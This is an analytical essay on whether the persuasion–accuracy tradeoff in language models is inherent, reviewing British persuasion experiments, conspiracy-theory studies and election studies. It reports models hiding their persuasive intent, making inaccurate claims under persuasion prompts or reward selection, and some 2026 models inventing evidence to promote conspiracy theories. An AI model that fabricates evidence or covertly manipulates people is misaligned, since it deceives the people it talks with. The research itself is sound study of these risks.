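# Whether the persuasion–accuracy tradeoff in language models is inherent or avoidable

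## What the tradeoff is and what it would mean for it to be inherent

The persuasion–accuracy tradeoff is the tendency of large language models to make less accurate factual claims when people train or instruct them to be more persuasive. The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a paper by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in Science in December 2025. Across three experiments in the United Kingdom, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

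*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion, separates rational persuasion, which works openly through reason, evidence and sound argument, from manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting weak points in how a person decides. It defines deception as manipulation that induces false beliefs. Rational persuasion does not by definition require false claims. The dispute is over whether a model must give up accuracy to persuade as strongly as possible, or whether the loss comes from how people have so far trained and prompted such models and what information they have given them.

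### How a persuasion experiment works

One issue that Hackenburg and colleagues used was whether the UK should lift its two-child cap on benefits. Participants rated three items about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their rating in a few words. They then chatted with a model that had been told which position to argue for and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The chats lasted two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same items again, and the researchers told them the purpose of the conversation.

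A control group answers the same questions without a persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinion at the end, in percentage points. Participants' answers change a little between the first and second time they are asked, even without persuasion, and the control group shows by how much. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the opinions recorded before the chat mainly make the estimate more precise. An effect of 10 points could mean that the conversation moved everyone by 10 points, or that it moved a fifth of the group by 50 and the rest not at all.

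Hackenburg and colleagues ran this design with 19 models, 707 political positions and 76,977 participants (42,357 distinct people, since some took part more than once). The average effect was 9.4 points. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the effect had faded to between 36% and 42% of its original size. An immediate rating also gives the listener no time to look anything up, so a persuader isn't penalized for a falsehood that the listener would have discovered the next day.

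Some experiments have no control group. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, assigned a model to argue for or against it, and measured each person's belief before and after the conversation. In place of a control group, they reasonably relied on earlier experiments in which people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated barely changed their beliefs. But because their participants were undecided and chose the theory they discussed, a 12-point shift in their study and a 12-point effect in the British one do not measure quite the same thing.

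### Prompts, post-training and reward models

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict text. Post-training is later training that shapes how the model behaves, for instance by teaching it to answer questions helpfully. A prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. Each conversation in the British experiments used one of eight prompts. The simplest told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others called for storytelling, moral appeals or, for the information prompt, new facts and research findings.

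Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other method used a reward model, a model that predicts how good a reply is. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far the listener's opinion would move. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The score didn't measure accuracy, so a reply that rested on an invented statistic ranked equally with an accurate one if both had the same predicted effect.

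### How researchers score accuracy

There were hundreds of thousands of claims, too many to check by hand, so models did most of the extraction and checking in two steps. First, GPT-4o read each message and extracted every checkable claim, except those that were obvious or common knowledge. It was instructed to make each claim understandable on its own by including the country, the period and any source, because a checker who sees only "the proposal would save £2 billion" cannot tell which proposal is meant. This produced 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages. The number of such claims in a conversation is its information density.

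A second version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with sources and a short explanation. Two common summaries of such ratings are the average and the share of claims that score above 50. Over all their conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues report an average of 77 and a share of 81%. To compare models, they computed the share within each conversation and then averaged over conversations, so a chat with two claims counts as much as a chat with twenty-five. This leaves out chats with no checkable claims. Adding safe, true claims also raises the share without removing any false ones. For example, adding ten true claims to two false ones raises accuracy from zero to 83%.

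To test the procedure, the researchers had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 messages. The model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average of the fact-checkers' ratings (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), while the two fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.67. Averaging two people's ratings removes some of their individual noise, which helps explain why the model's ratings matched the average better than the fact-checkers' ratings matched each other. But the low correlation between the fact-checkers also means that careful professionals differ a good deal over how accurate a political claim is.

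The test is also better evidence of differences in accuracy between claims than of their absolute accuracy, because a checker that scored every claim ten points lower than the humans did would still correlate perfectly with them. All 198 messages came from a single model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The test could easily have missed a bias against true but obscure claims, which the checker may mark down because it cannot find a source for them. Such a bias would penalise the persuaders that use the most obscure material.

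Evidence from outside the experiments is less favorable to automated fact-checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could reproduce the verdicts of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact on more than 6,000 claims. One of the models was the same search-enabled GPT-4o that rated the British claims. Models without web search did poorly, scoring roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and web search brought only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were on the web. The sources the models cited leaned strongly liberal. The task was harder than the British one because a model had to match one of six labels exactly, whereas mistaking "mostly true" for "true" would not move a claim across a cutoff of 50. I would still trust large differences in accuracy between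 conditions, but I would be suspicious of small ones and of comparisons between left-wing and right-wing arguments.

Scores from different studies are not directly comparable either. Costello and colleagues used another search-enabled model, Perplexity's Sonar, and classified a claim as false if it scored below 40. They counted about 35 claims in an average conversation, of which 12 or 13 were concrete and relevant to the conspiracy theory; the British average was 5.6 claims in total. All of these procedures also score each claim separately, so a message that misleads with true statements can still score highly.

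### The price of accuracy

With both quantities in hand, the question can take an exact form. Let *s* stand for a whole set-up: a model together with its training, its prompt and any sources it can consult. Write E(*s*) for its persuasive effect and A(*s*) for its accuracy. Then let P(*a*) be the largest persuasive effect that any available set-up can reach with accuracy of at least *a*:

P(*a*) = max { E(*s*) : A(*s*) ≥ *a* }

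Raising *a* removes set-ups from the list and adds none. The best set-up on the shorter list cannot beat the best on the full list, so P(*a*) never rises as *a* rises. In this weak sense, a tradeoff exists by definition for accuracy or any other requirement. For example, requiring every message to avoid the letter *q* could not raise the maximum either.

The loss from requiring accuracy *a* is P(0) − P(*a*), the drop in persuasive effect when the best possible persuader has to meet that standard. The argument does not establish the size of this loss, which may be zero. If the strongest persuader is 85% accurate, requiring 80% accuracy does not reduce persuasion, and P is flat up to 85%. The severity of the tradeoff depends on how steeply P falls above 85%. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where improving one measure means reducing the other.

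Most of the confusion in this debate comes from reading the frontier off a handful of existing systems. Here is an invented case with five possible set-ups, of which researchers have tested three:

| Set-up | Tested | Persuasive effect (points) | Accuracy (share of claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | yes | 6 | 90% |
| W | yes | 9 | 80% |
| X | yes | 12 | 70% |
| Y | no | 13 | 85% |
| Z | no | 12 | 92% |

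Among the three tested set-ups, the correlation is perfectly negative, with each 3-point gain in persuasion accompanied by a 10-percentage-point drop in accuracy. Reaching 90% accuracy lowers the maximum persuasion by only 1 point, because P(0) is 13 (from Y) and P(90%) is 12 (from Z). Someone who looked only at the tested set-ups would estimate a loss of 6 points, the gap between X and V. All three lie below the frontier, and each could improve on both measures: V by changing to Z, X by changing to Y, and W by changing to either.

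Some real systems are also below the frontier. In the third British experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a persuasive effect of 10.51 points with 81% of its claims accurate, while Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had an effect of 9.05 points with 69% accurate. Grok-3 was both less persuasive and less accurate, so its inaccuracy cannot have been necessary for its persuasive effect. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of open models by 4.89 percentage points, and Hackenburg and colleagues detected no change in the models' persuasiveness.

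A randomised comparison is better evidence than a correlation across models because it can show that a given prompt or training method caused both the gain in persuasion and the loss of accuracy. But it compares only two set-ups, and the change from one to the other may be along the frontier or well inside it. It also doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the British study, warns against that inference in its plain-language account, *How do AI models persuade?*

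Experiments can put a lower bound on P but not an upper bound. For example, once somebody has built a persuader with an effect of 12 points and 92% accuracy, P(92%) is at least 12. If a remedy raises accuracy without reducing the persuasive effect, the earlier loss of accuracy was avoidable in that set-up. A failed remedy is much weaker evidence that the loss was unavoidable, because another remedy might work. Further research could also raise or lower the estimate of how much persuasion is lost by requiring accuracy. A stronger persuader built without any accuracy requirement, for instance, would raise P(0) and so increase the estimated loss.

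### Three meanings of "inherent"

People who call the tradeoff inherent may mean that it is logically necessary. That is true in the thin sense just given, but it has no practical implications, because the logic holds whether the size of the tradeoff is zero or ten points.

They may instead mean that optimizing for persuasion produces inaccuracy by default. Jones and Bergen list three ways a model can come to produce persuasive or deceptive text: from examples in its original training data, from direct reward during later training, and from instructions in the prompt. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) isolates the second by training two small open models through trial and error and rewarding them only for shifting a simulated listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the measured shift rose from 0.49 in one model and 0.37 in the other to 0.86 in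 both, and fabricated claims multiplied.

That result shows what a reward that ignores truth can produce. It does not establish P(*a*) at high accuracy, because the reward did not favour accurate persuaders over inaccurate ones. The default could hold even if accuracy did not reduce persuasion at all. If true and false claims move listeners equally, a reward for moving them does not favour true claims, and false ones are easier to produce because a model can always make up a claim that fits the argument.

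On the third meaning, the tradeoff exists only when the conclusion is false or weakly supported, so P depends on what the persuader is arguing for. Costello and colleagues have the most direct evidence. Their own automated check rated 91% of the conspiracy theories that participants named as false (89% to 94% in each experiment). When they instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in a separate experiment without the instruction. It lowered belief by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Part of the drop in its power to raise belief came from the conversations, about 15%, in which the model would not argue for the theory at all. Those conversations don't show how well an accurate persuader could do if it tried.

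Conspiracy theories are a convenient test because most of them are plainly false, but political positions seldom are. For example, no fact-checker can rate the statement that the UK should lift the two-child cap, and there may be good evidence on both sides. If the conditional reading is right, the weaker the honest case for such a position, the more persuasiveness an advocate should lose by making only that case.

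The consequences depend on which reading is correct. If inaccuracy is only a default, developers can change what they reward and lose little persuasiveness. If accuracy makes models less persuasive only when they argue for false conclusions, most people would welcome that. The tradeoff would be harmful if P fell steeply even for well-supported conclusions. An honest vaccination campaign would then lose ground to a rival that made things up, and anyone who wanted to win an argument would have a reason to care less about accuracy.

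## The experiments that found persuasion rising as accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a model persuasive and examined accuracy last. They tested "levers", their word for things an operator can change about a persuader, such as the choice of model, its training, its prompt and what it knows about the listener. The strongest levers led models to make more factual claims, so the researchers checked whether those claims were accurate. They did not include a condition designed to keep the model accurate.

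### Three experiments in six months

The first experiment ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 29,560 participants, nearly all of whom had two conversations. In one, a randomly chosen model from a set of 13 argued for one of ten positions from YouGov polls, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public places. In the other, GPT-4o argued for one of 697 other positions. Some of these also came from YouGov, and GPT-4o wrote the rest, on subjects from water infrastructure to voter ID. The researchers then used both sets of conversations to train models to be more persuasive.

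The second experiment, in March and April 2025, tested that training. Most of its 27,605 participants talked with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, in a version with either 8 billion or 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The third, in April and May, had 19,812 participants and used four commercial models: GPT-4.5, Grok-3, and the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o.

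The researchers randomly assigned each participant a position and a model, and in most conditions a prompt and training method too. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic, such as dogs or working from home. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, slightly more in some conditions than in others. The main results held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their starting opinion. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, not a representative sample, but weighting them to match the UK census by age, sex and education made little difference to the results.

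The researchers report how conversation and personalization affected persuasion, but not how they affected accuracy. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points further. Using information about the listener, such as their opinions, age and politics, added only 0.43 points on average.

### The information prompt

The information prompt worked best of the eight. Its average effect across the experiments was 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. A debating style (+1.26 points) and a free choice among all the strategies (+1.37) also beat the basic prompt. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think made no difference on average. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic prompt, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length before arguing.

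In the information prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a canvasser who specializes in evidence. It was to lead with the most compelling data and research findings, focus on information the listener was unlikely to know, cite specific studies and expert opinions, and make a logical case rather than an emotional one. The prompt describes the model's main tool as "new, relevant information presented clearly and authoritatively".

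In their methods section, Hackenburg and colleagues summarize this strategy as presenting "lots of high-quality facts", but the prompt itself doesn't include that phrase or tell the model to be accurate or truthful. A model could follow the prompt fully while citing an invented study. The prompt may even have pushed models towards error, because facts that a listener is unlikely to know tend to be obscure, and the details of a specific study are easy to get wrong from memory. The researchers did not test that explanation, though it fits the results of the third experiment. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the average under the seven other prompts, and the second is the result under the information prompt.

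| Model | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Accuracy (share of claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

All four models became more persuasive and less accurate, but by very different amounts. Grok-3 lost 28 percentage points of accuracy and gained 2.8 points of persuasion, while GPT-4.5 lost 10 and gained 5. If falsehoods were what made the models more persuasive, Grok-3 should have gained the most. Four models are too few to rule that explanation out, but the results don't support it. GPT-4.5 and the March version of GPT-4o were also about equally persuasive under the information prompt, although GPT-4.5 was ten percentage points more accurate.

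Participants did not seem to notice the errors. After each conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they had learned a lot. For the March version of GPT-4o, the average was 71 under the other prompts and 80 under the information prompt, the highest of the four models, even though well over a third of its claims were inaccurate.

The other prompts are not an honest baseline either. In the storytelling prompt, the researchers told the model to open with a story about someone it had recently spoken to online, which it had to make up. Fact-checkers can verify little in an anecdote about an unnamed person, so inventing one would have little effect on the accuracy score. The drop under the information prompt is therefore a drop in the accuracy of checkable claims, and it doesn't show that the model was more truthful when it told stories.

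### Choosing among drafts

The reward model picked among replies that the persuading model had already drafted, without changing the instructions. On the Llama models, it added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The small version's effect rose the most, by 51% from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which brought it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

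To train the reward model, the researchers cut each conversation off after every turn and had the model predict how persuaded the listener would be at the end. Its side tasks, which didn't measure accuracy either, were to predict the listener's next message, whether the listener had given the last reply a thumbs up, and how the listener would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy.

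The loss of accuracy was still small compared with the losses under the information prompt. One reason may be that choosing among a dozen drafts is weak optimization. The reward model could only select a reply that the persuading model was already likely to write, and all the drafts for each turn came from the same prompt. The chosen replies added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation, whereas the information prompt added between 8 and 22 in the third experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a reward model choosing across prompts would persuade better, but they did not test how that would affect accuracy.

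The reward model had less effect on the commercial models. In the second experiment, it did not detectably change their persuasiveness. In the third, where it chose among 20 drafts, it increased persuasion by 0.80 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by only 0.30 percentage points, well within what chance could produce. The researchers suggest that heavily trained commercial models write more uniform drafts, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

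The effects in the third experiment are too small to show whether persuasion rose without a loss of accuracy. On the Llama models, each point of persuasion came with a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy. At that rate, the third experiment's persuasion gain of 0.80 points would come with an accuracy loss of about 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1.08 points to a gain of 0.47, so it includes both that loss and no loss.

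### Imitating successful conversations

Supervised fine-tuning was an exception to the pattern of persuasion rising as accuracy fell. It made the Llama models 4.89 percentage points more accurate and increased persuasion by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points. The tuned models also made slightly more claims, an increase of 0.42 per conversation.

To choose the examples, Hackenburg and colleagues first discarded conversations from six weak models. For each remaining conversation, they estimated how far the listener's opinion would move, based on their starting opinion, the issue and their personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which opinions moved furthest beyond that estimate. As with the reward model, they did not select for whether the claims were true.

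The researchers don't explain why accuracy rose, but the Llama models may have picked up GPT-4o's more careful way of stating facts by imitating its successes. Judging by the sample sizes, about three-quarters of the conversations left in the pool came from GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 71% for the small Llama model and 77% for the large one before persuasion training in the second experiment.

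Prompting may also explain the difference. The fine-tuned models received none of the eight rhetorical prompts, while the untuned models did, and an eighth of the untuned models' conversations used the information prompt. The 4.89-point difference therefore combines the effects of training and of dropping the prompts, and the published results do not separate the two.

Some participants talked with a Llama model that had both kinds of training. The fine-tuned model drafted the replies and the reward model picked one. The persuasive effect was 9.1 points for the small version and 9.9 for the large one, up from 5.9 and 7.6 without persuasion training. The researchers give no accuracy figure for this combination. If the two effects on accuracy simply add up, its claims were about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the models without persuasion training. The combination would then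 have been both more persuasive and more accurate, although neither training method took account of truth.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

The largest shift between two versions of a model came from training that the researchers did not carry out. OpenAI updated GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in size and different only in their post-training, which they could not observe in detail. In the third experiment, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower.

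The first of those two figures includes conversations in which the reward model picked the replies, and the second does not. Without the reward model, the persuasive effect rose by 3.15 points, from 8.6 to 11.8, while accuracy fell from 89% to 76%. The researchers' trend line across all models predicts a gain of only 1.59 points from using ten times as much computing power in a model's original training.

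The newer version also made more claims, averaging 9.4 per conversation under the seven prompts other than the information prompt, against 2.9 for the older version. But the number of claims cannot explain the whole loss of accuracy. With the information prompt, the older version averaged 10.9 claims, and 84% of them were accurate. Without that prompt, the newer version made fewer claims, but only 78% were accurate.

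Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the update changed, so this comparison does little to explain why persuasion and accuracy moved in opposite directions. OpenAI may have rewarded longer answers, a more confident tone or something else that users liked. The comparison does show that a developer can change both persuasion and accuracy substantially without anyone running a persuasion experiment. The estimated accuracy loss also depends on the automated checker, which the researchers had tested against human fact-checkers only on messages from the older version.

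### The most persuasive conditions

Someone running a real campaign would use every technique that made a model more persuasive. To estimate how persuasive such a model would be, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict opinion change from the experiment, model, training, prompt and use of personal information. They picked the 500 conversations with the largest predicted opinion change, then checked how far the participants' opinions had actually moved. They made each prediction with a forest fitted without that conversation, so a conversation could not be picked just because its own participant's opinion had moved a lot.

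The average effect in these 500 conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations in the analysis. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. (Hackenburg and colleagues reported 22.1 claims and 29.7% in their July 2025 preprint.) Multiplying the averages gives roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation among the most persuasive conversations and about one overall.

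This estimates how inaccurate a persuader becomes when its operator cares only about persuasion. The forest used no accuracy data, so it could not select the more accurate of two equally persuasive set-ups. GPT-4.5 and the March version of GPT-4o were one such pair. Choosing the right model and prompt also achieved most of the 15.9 points. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 with the information prompt reached 15.5 points, and 72% of its claims were accurate.

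### What random assignment can establish

Hackenburg and colleagues write in their abstract that where these methods increased persuasiveness, they "systematically decreased factual accuracy". That describes the information prompt well, but it is too strong for the reward model when used with commercial models, where any loss of accuracy was too small to detect. It also doesn't apply to model size. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

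Where the losses in accuracy are large, random assignment is good evidence that the factor being tested caused them. For the March version of GPT-4o, for example, chance differences between participants assigned to the information prompt and those assigned to another prompt could hardly explain a 16-point gap. However, the accuracy comparison is not fully randomized, as the persuasion comparison is, because a conversation has an accuracy score only if the model made at least one checkable claim, while every participant who finished has an opinion score. In the third experiment, about a quarter of conversations under the other prompts contained no such claim, against fewer than 1% under the information prompt. If models without the information prompt mostly made no checkable claims on issues where they had few facts, their scores would come from the easier issues. This could explain some of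 the measured drop, although it is hard to see how it could produce all of Grok-3's fall from 73% to 45%.

A bigger limitation is that each intervention changed many things at once. The information prompt raised the number of claims, but it also asked for novelty, citations and an authoritative tone, and it discouraged emotional appeals. Any of these could have affected persuasion, accuracy or both. The number of claims cannot be the only factor in persuasion. In the third experiment, the prompt built on other people's opinions produced 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic prompt, but was slightly less persuasive.

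The results also allow a first, crude estimate of how much persuasion is lost by requiring accuracy. Among the eight combinations of model and prompt in the table, the largest effect is 15.5 points if at least 70% of claims must be accurate, 11.8 points at 75%, and 10.5 at 80%. By this estimate, going from no requirement to 80% accuracy reduces the persuasive effect by about 5 points, or a third.

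The true loss is probably smaller. The 10.5 points are GPT-4.5's average over seven prompts, including the two that did worst across the experiments, so its better prompts may well have persuaded more at a similar accuracy. More importantly, all eight combinations come from models that were told to persuade but not told to be accurate. The experiments did not test an obvious candidate for a better combination, the information prompt with an added instruction to use only true claims.

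## How accuracy differs across models, model sizes and sides of an argument

GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were about equally persuasive under the information prompt, but their accuracy differed by ten percentage points. That wouldn't happen if a fixed law tied persuasion to inaccuracy, because equally persuasive models would then make false claims at the same rate. One pair could be a fluke, so comparisons across many models, and between opposite sides of the same argument, are a better test.

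### Larger models with the same training

Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models from two families, Qwen and Llama, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They measured a model's size by the computation used in its original training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. The largest model had used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest.

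Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points of persuasion, and the larger models were also more accurate. The large Llama 3.1 model, for example, used about 50 times as much computing power as the small one. Before any persuasion training, it was 1.7 points more persuasive and six percentage points more accurate.

A likely reason larger models are more accurate is that they store more facts. A model trained on more text, with more parameters to store it, can recall a real study where a smaller model would have to guess. The comparison doesn't show whether the parameters or the text mattered more, because the measure of size combines both.

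### Why commercial models break the pattern

In the second British experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model, although outside estimates suggest GPT-4.5 used about 280 times as much computing power. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model more than two years older and far smaller by the same estimates. Size didn't reliably predict persuasion among commercial models either. Persuasion rose by an estimated 0.32 points for each tenfold increase in computing power (95% confidence interval −1.18 to 1.85).

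These comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, because developers usually change the post-training too when they build a larger model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 differ in size, training data and what OpenAI rewarded in post-training. If post-training lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy by more than its size raised it, GPT-4.5 would score worse than a smaller model. The 12.5-point drop between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that post-training can have effects that large.

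GPT-4.5's low accuracy may also be partly due to the particular experiment. In the second experiment, 56% of its claims were accurate under the information prompt and 70% under the other prompts. These figures are 16 and 12 percentage points lower than in the third experiment, even though both experiments drew on the same set of political positions. A model's accuracy can therefore differ between experiments about as much as GPT-4.5's and GPT-3.5's differed within one. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a "concerning decline" in accuracy among the newest and largest models, but these results are weak evidence for a general trend.

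### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) tested models that argued for opposing candidates in three national elections. American participants rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two. The candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in the Canadian experiment, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in the Polish one. The models were prompted to be positive, respectful and fact-based. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas the models in the British experiments were instructed to hide their intent to persuade.

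The election experiments had no control group, so the effects in the table are the difference in final preference between people who talked with one side's AI and people who talked with the other's. If both sides persuaded equally well, each moved people by about half that amount. The accuracy scores are averages of the ratings from 0 to 100 that a search-enabled model from Perplexity gave to whole messages, so they are not comparable with the British figures, which are shares of accurate claims.

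| Election | Participants | Difference in preference (points) | Average accuracy | How much lower the right-leaning side scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | about 78 | 22.5 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | about 81 | 2.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | about 79 | 6.3 |

The conversations mostly moved people who had opposed the AI's candidate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, these participants moved by roughly two to four points in the United States and by about 10 in Canada and Poland. The share of participants who said they would vote for the AI's candidate also rose, by one to two percentage points in the United States and five to seven in Canada. About a third of the American effect on preferences remained a month later.

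Nature published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies alongside the paper, as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). In the replies, the researchers suggest that the American effect was smaller because voters had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. They also report that the pro-Trump AI was much less accurate than the pro-Harris AI but no more persuasive. The same was true of the right-leaning sides in Canada and Poland. However, the experiments don't show how persuasive a more accurate pro-Trump AI would have been.

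Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment with 501 participants on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Among people without extreme views, those who talked with an AI arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with one arguing against it. The effect was much larger than in any of the elections, yet the median accuracy score was 90, and the two sides' scores differed by only about one point, well within chance. Voters probably had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about presidential candidates, which would make them easier to persuade with accurate claims.

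### Removing the facts

A model might avoid false claims by making fewer claims. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues gave some of the models a prompt that prohibited facts and evidence. The difference in preference between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, removing personalization had no detectable effect, and neither did separately removing their detailed advice on how to persuade.

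The no-facts messages scored 4.7 points lower for accuracy than the ordinary ones in Canada and about one point lower in Poland, where the difference could be due to chance. Without facts, a model can still make vague claims that a checker rates as false, such as that a politician has never wavered. Because the no-facts model in Canada was both less persuasive and less accurate, its results don't show how much persuasiveness a model would lose by being more accurate.

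The fall in persuasion is also weaker evidence that facts persuade than it first appears, because the prompt prohibited rationality, critical thinking, counterevidence and alternative explanations as well as facts. One referee called the wording "extremely lobotomizing" and asked what an unspecific fact would be. The researchers replied that the models mostly told stories instead. The result shows that models persuade much better when they can argue from evidence, but not how much of the difference comes from the evidence and how much from the reasoning around it.

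### Why right-leaning arguments scored lower

The American accuracy gap was largest at the start of the conversation. Lin and colleagues' regression implies average scores of about 88 for the pro-Harris AI and 53 for the pro-Trump AI in the opening message, and about 92 and 83 by the fourth.

They had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants to check whether the gap was specific to their system, which combined GPT-4o with a Perplexity search model. The pro-Trump replies were less accurate for every model, by about 49 points on average. Overall accuracy varied widely between models of similar size. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 62, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, averaged 38.

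In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025), who refereed the paper, attribute the asymmetry to imbalances in what models "know". Models from different companies learn from much of the same writing, so a shared gap in knowledge could explain why all 12 were less accurate when arguing for Trump. But nobody tested this explanation, and it doesn't easily account for the narrowing gap. The system in the experiment could search the web, and its pro-Trump messages became 30 points more accurate within a few turns. If it had lacked true things to say for Trump, its accuracy should have fallen as it ran out of them. Later messages may simply have been easier to get right because they answered a participant's specific points.

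The models may instead have learned how each candidate's supporters argue, including their errors. This would also produce the same pattern across companies, but whether it fits the evidence depends on how accurate human partisans are. A third possibility is that the honest case for some candidates is weaker, at least on the topics that participants chose. In the test of 12 models, the gap was about nine points wider when the subject was a candidate's character rather than policy. Testing this explanation requires a measure of how strong each honest case is, and using the accuracy of the AI's arguments as that measure would be circular.

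The checker could also be biased. It marked down a message crediting Trump's tax reforms with economic growth, partly because it left out growth that began under Barack Obama. It also marked down a claim that Harris had been unwavering on healthcare and immigration, because she had changed some of her positions. Judgments like the first concern what a message leaves out as much as whether its statements are false, and a checker's sources can influence them. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources search-enabled models cite lean strongly liberal.

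Lin and colleagues defend the checker with two tests. In the first, its ratings of 207 news articles correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, but these were news articles rather than arguments for a candidate. In the second, 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans judged its verdicts on 80 of the AI's statements, and the average rater agreed with every verdict. But the raters had already seen the checker's verdicts, and agreeing with a verdict is easier than reaching it independently. Their agreement was also mild, averaging 4.37 on a six-point scale.

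Bias in the checker is still unlikely to explain most of the American gap, because the same checker scored the same two sides only about nine points apart by the fourth message. Bias could more easily explain the gaps of 2.2 points in Canada and 6.3 in Poland. Vargiu and Nai write that claims for right-leaning candidates were "substantially more inaccurate" across countries, which overstates the gap in Canada. Most of the American gap probably comes from something specific to Trump or to American political argument, rather than from a general difficulty in arguing for the right.

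### Models from 2026

The newest models differ even more. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues kept the conspiracy-theory design but randomly assigned each of 1,272 Americans to one of four newer models. The models kept their normal safety training, but the prompt explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the participant's theory.

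| Model | Developer | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 refused outright to promote the conspiracy theory in 15.6% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%, so participants it was supposed to convince became less convinced. Its low rate of false claims is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it could promote a conspiracy theory. Its behavior does show that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote one, even when allowed to lie.

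Of the three models that followed instructions, Claude raised belief in the theories the most and was also the most accurate. Its lead over Grok in persuasion could be due to chance, but Grok made false claims about twice as often with no visible gain in persuasiveness. Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. When the models argued against the theories, the order reversed, with Gemini lowering belief by 25.3 points, Grok by 18.5 and Claude by 17.1.

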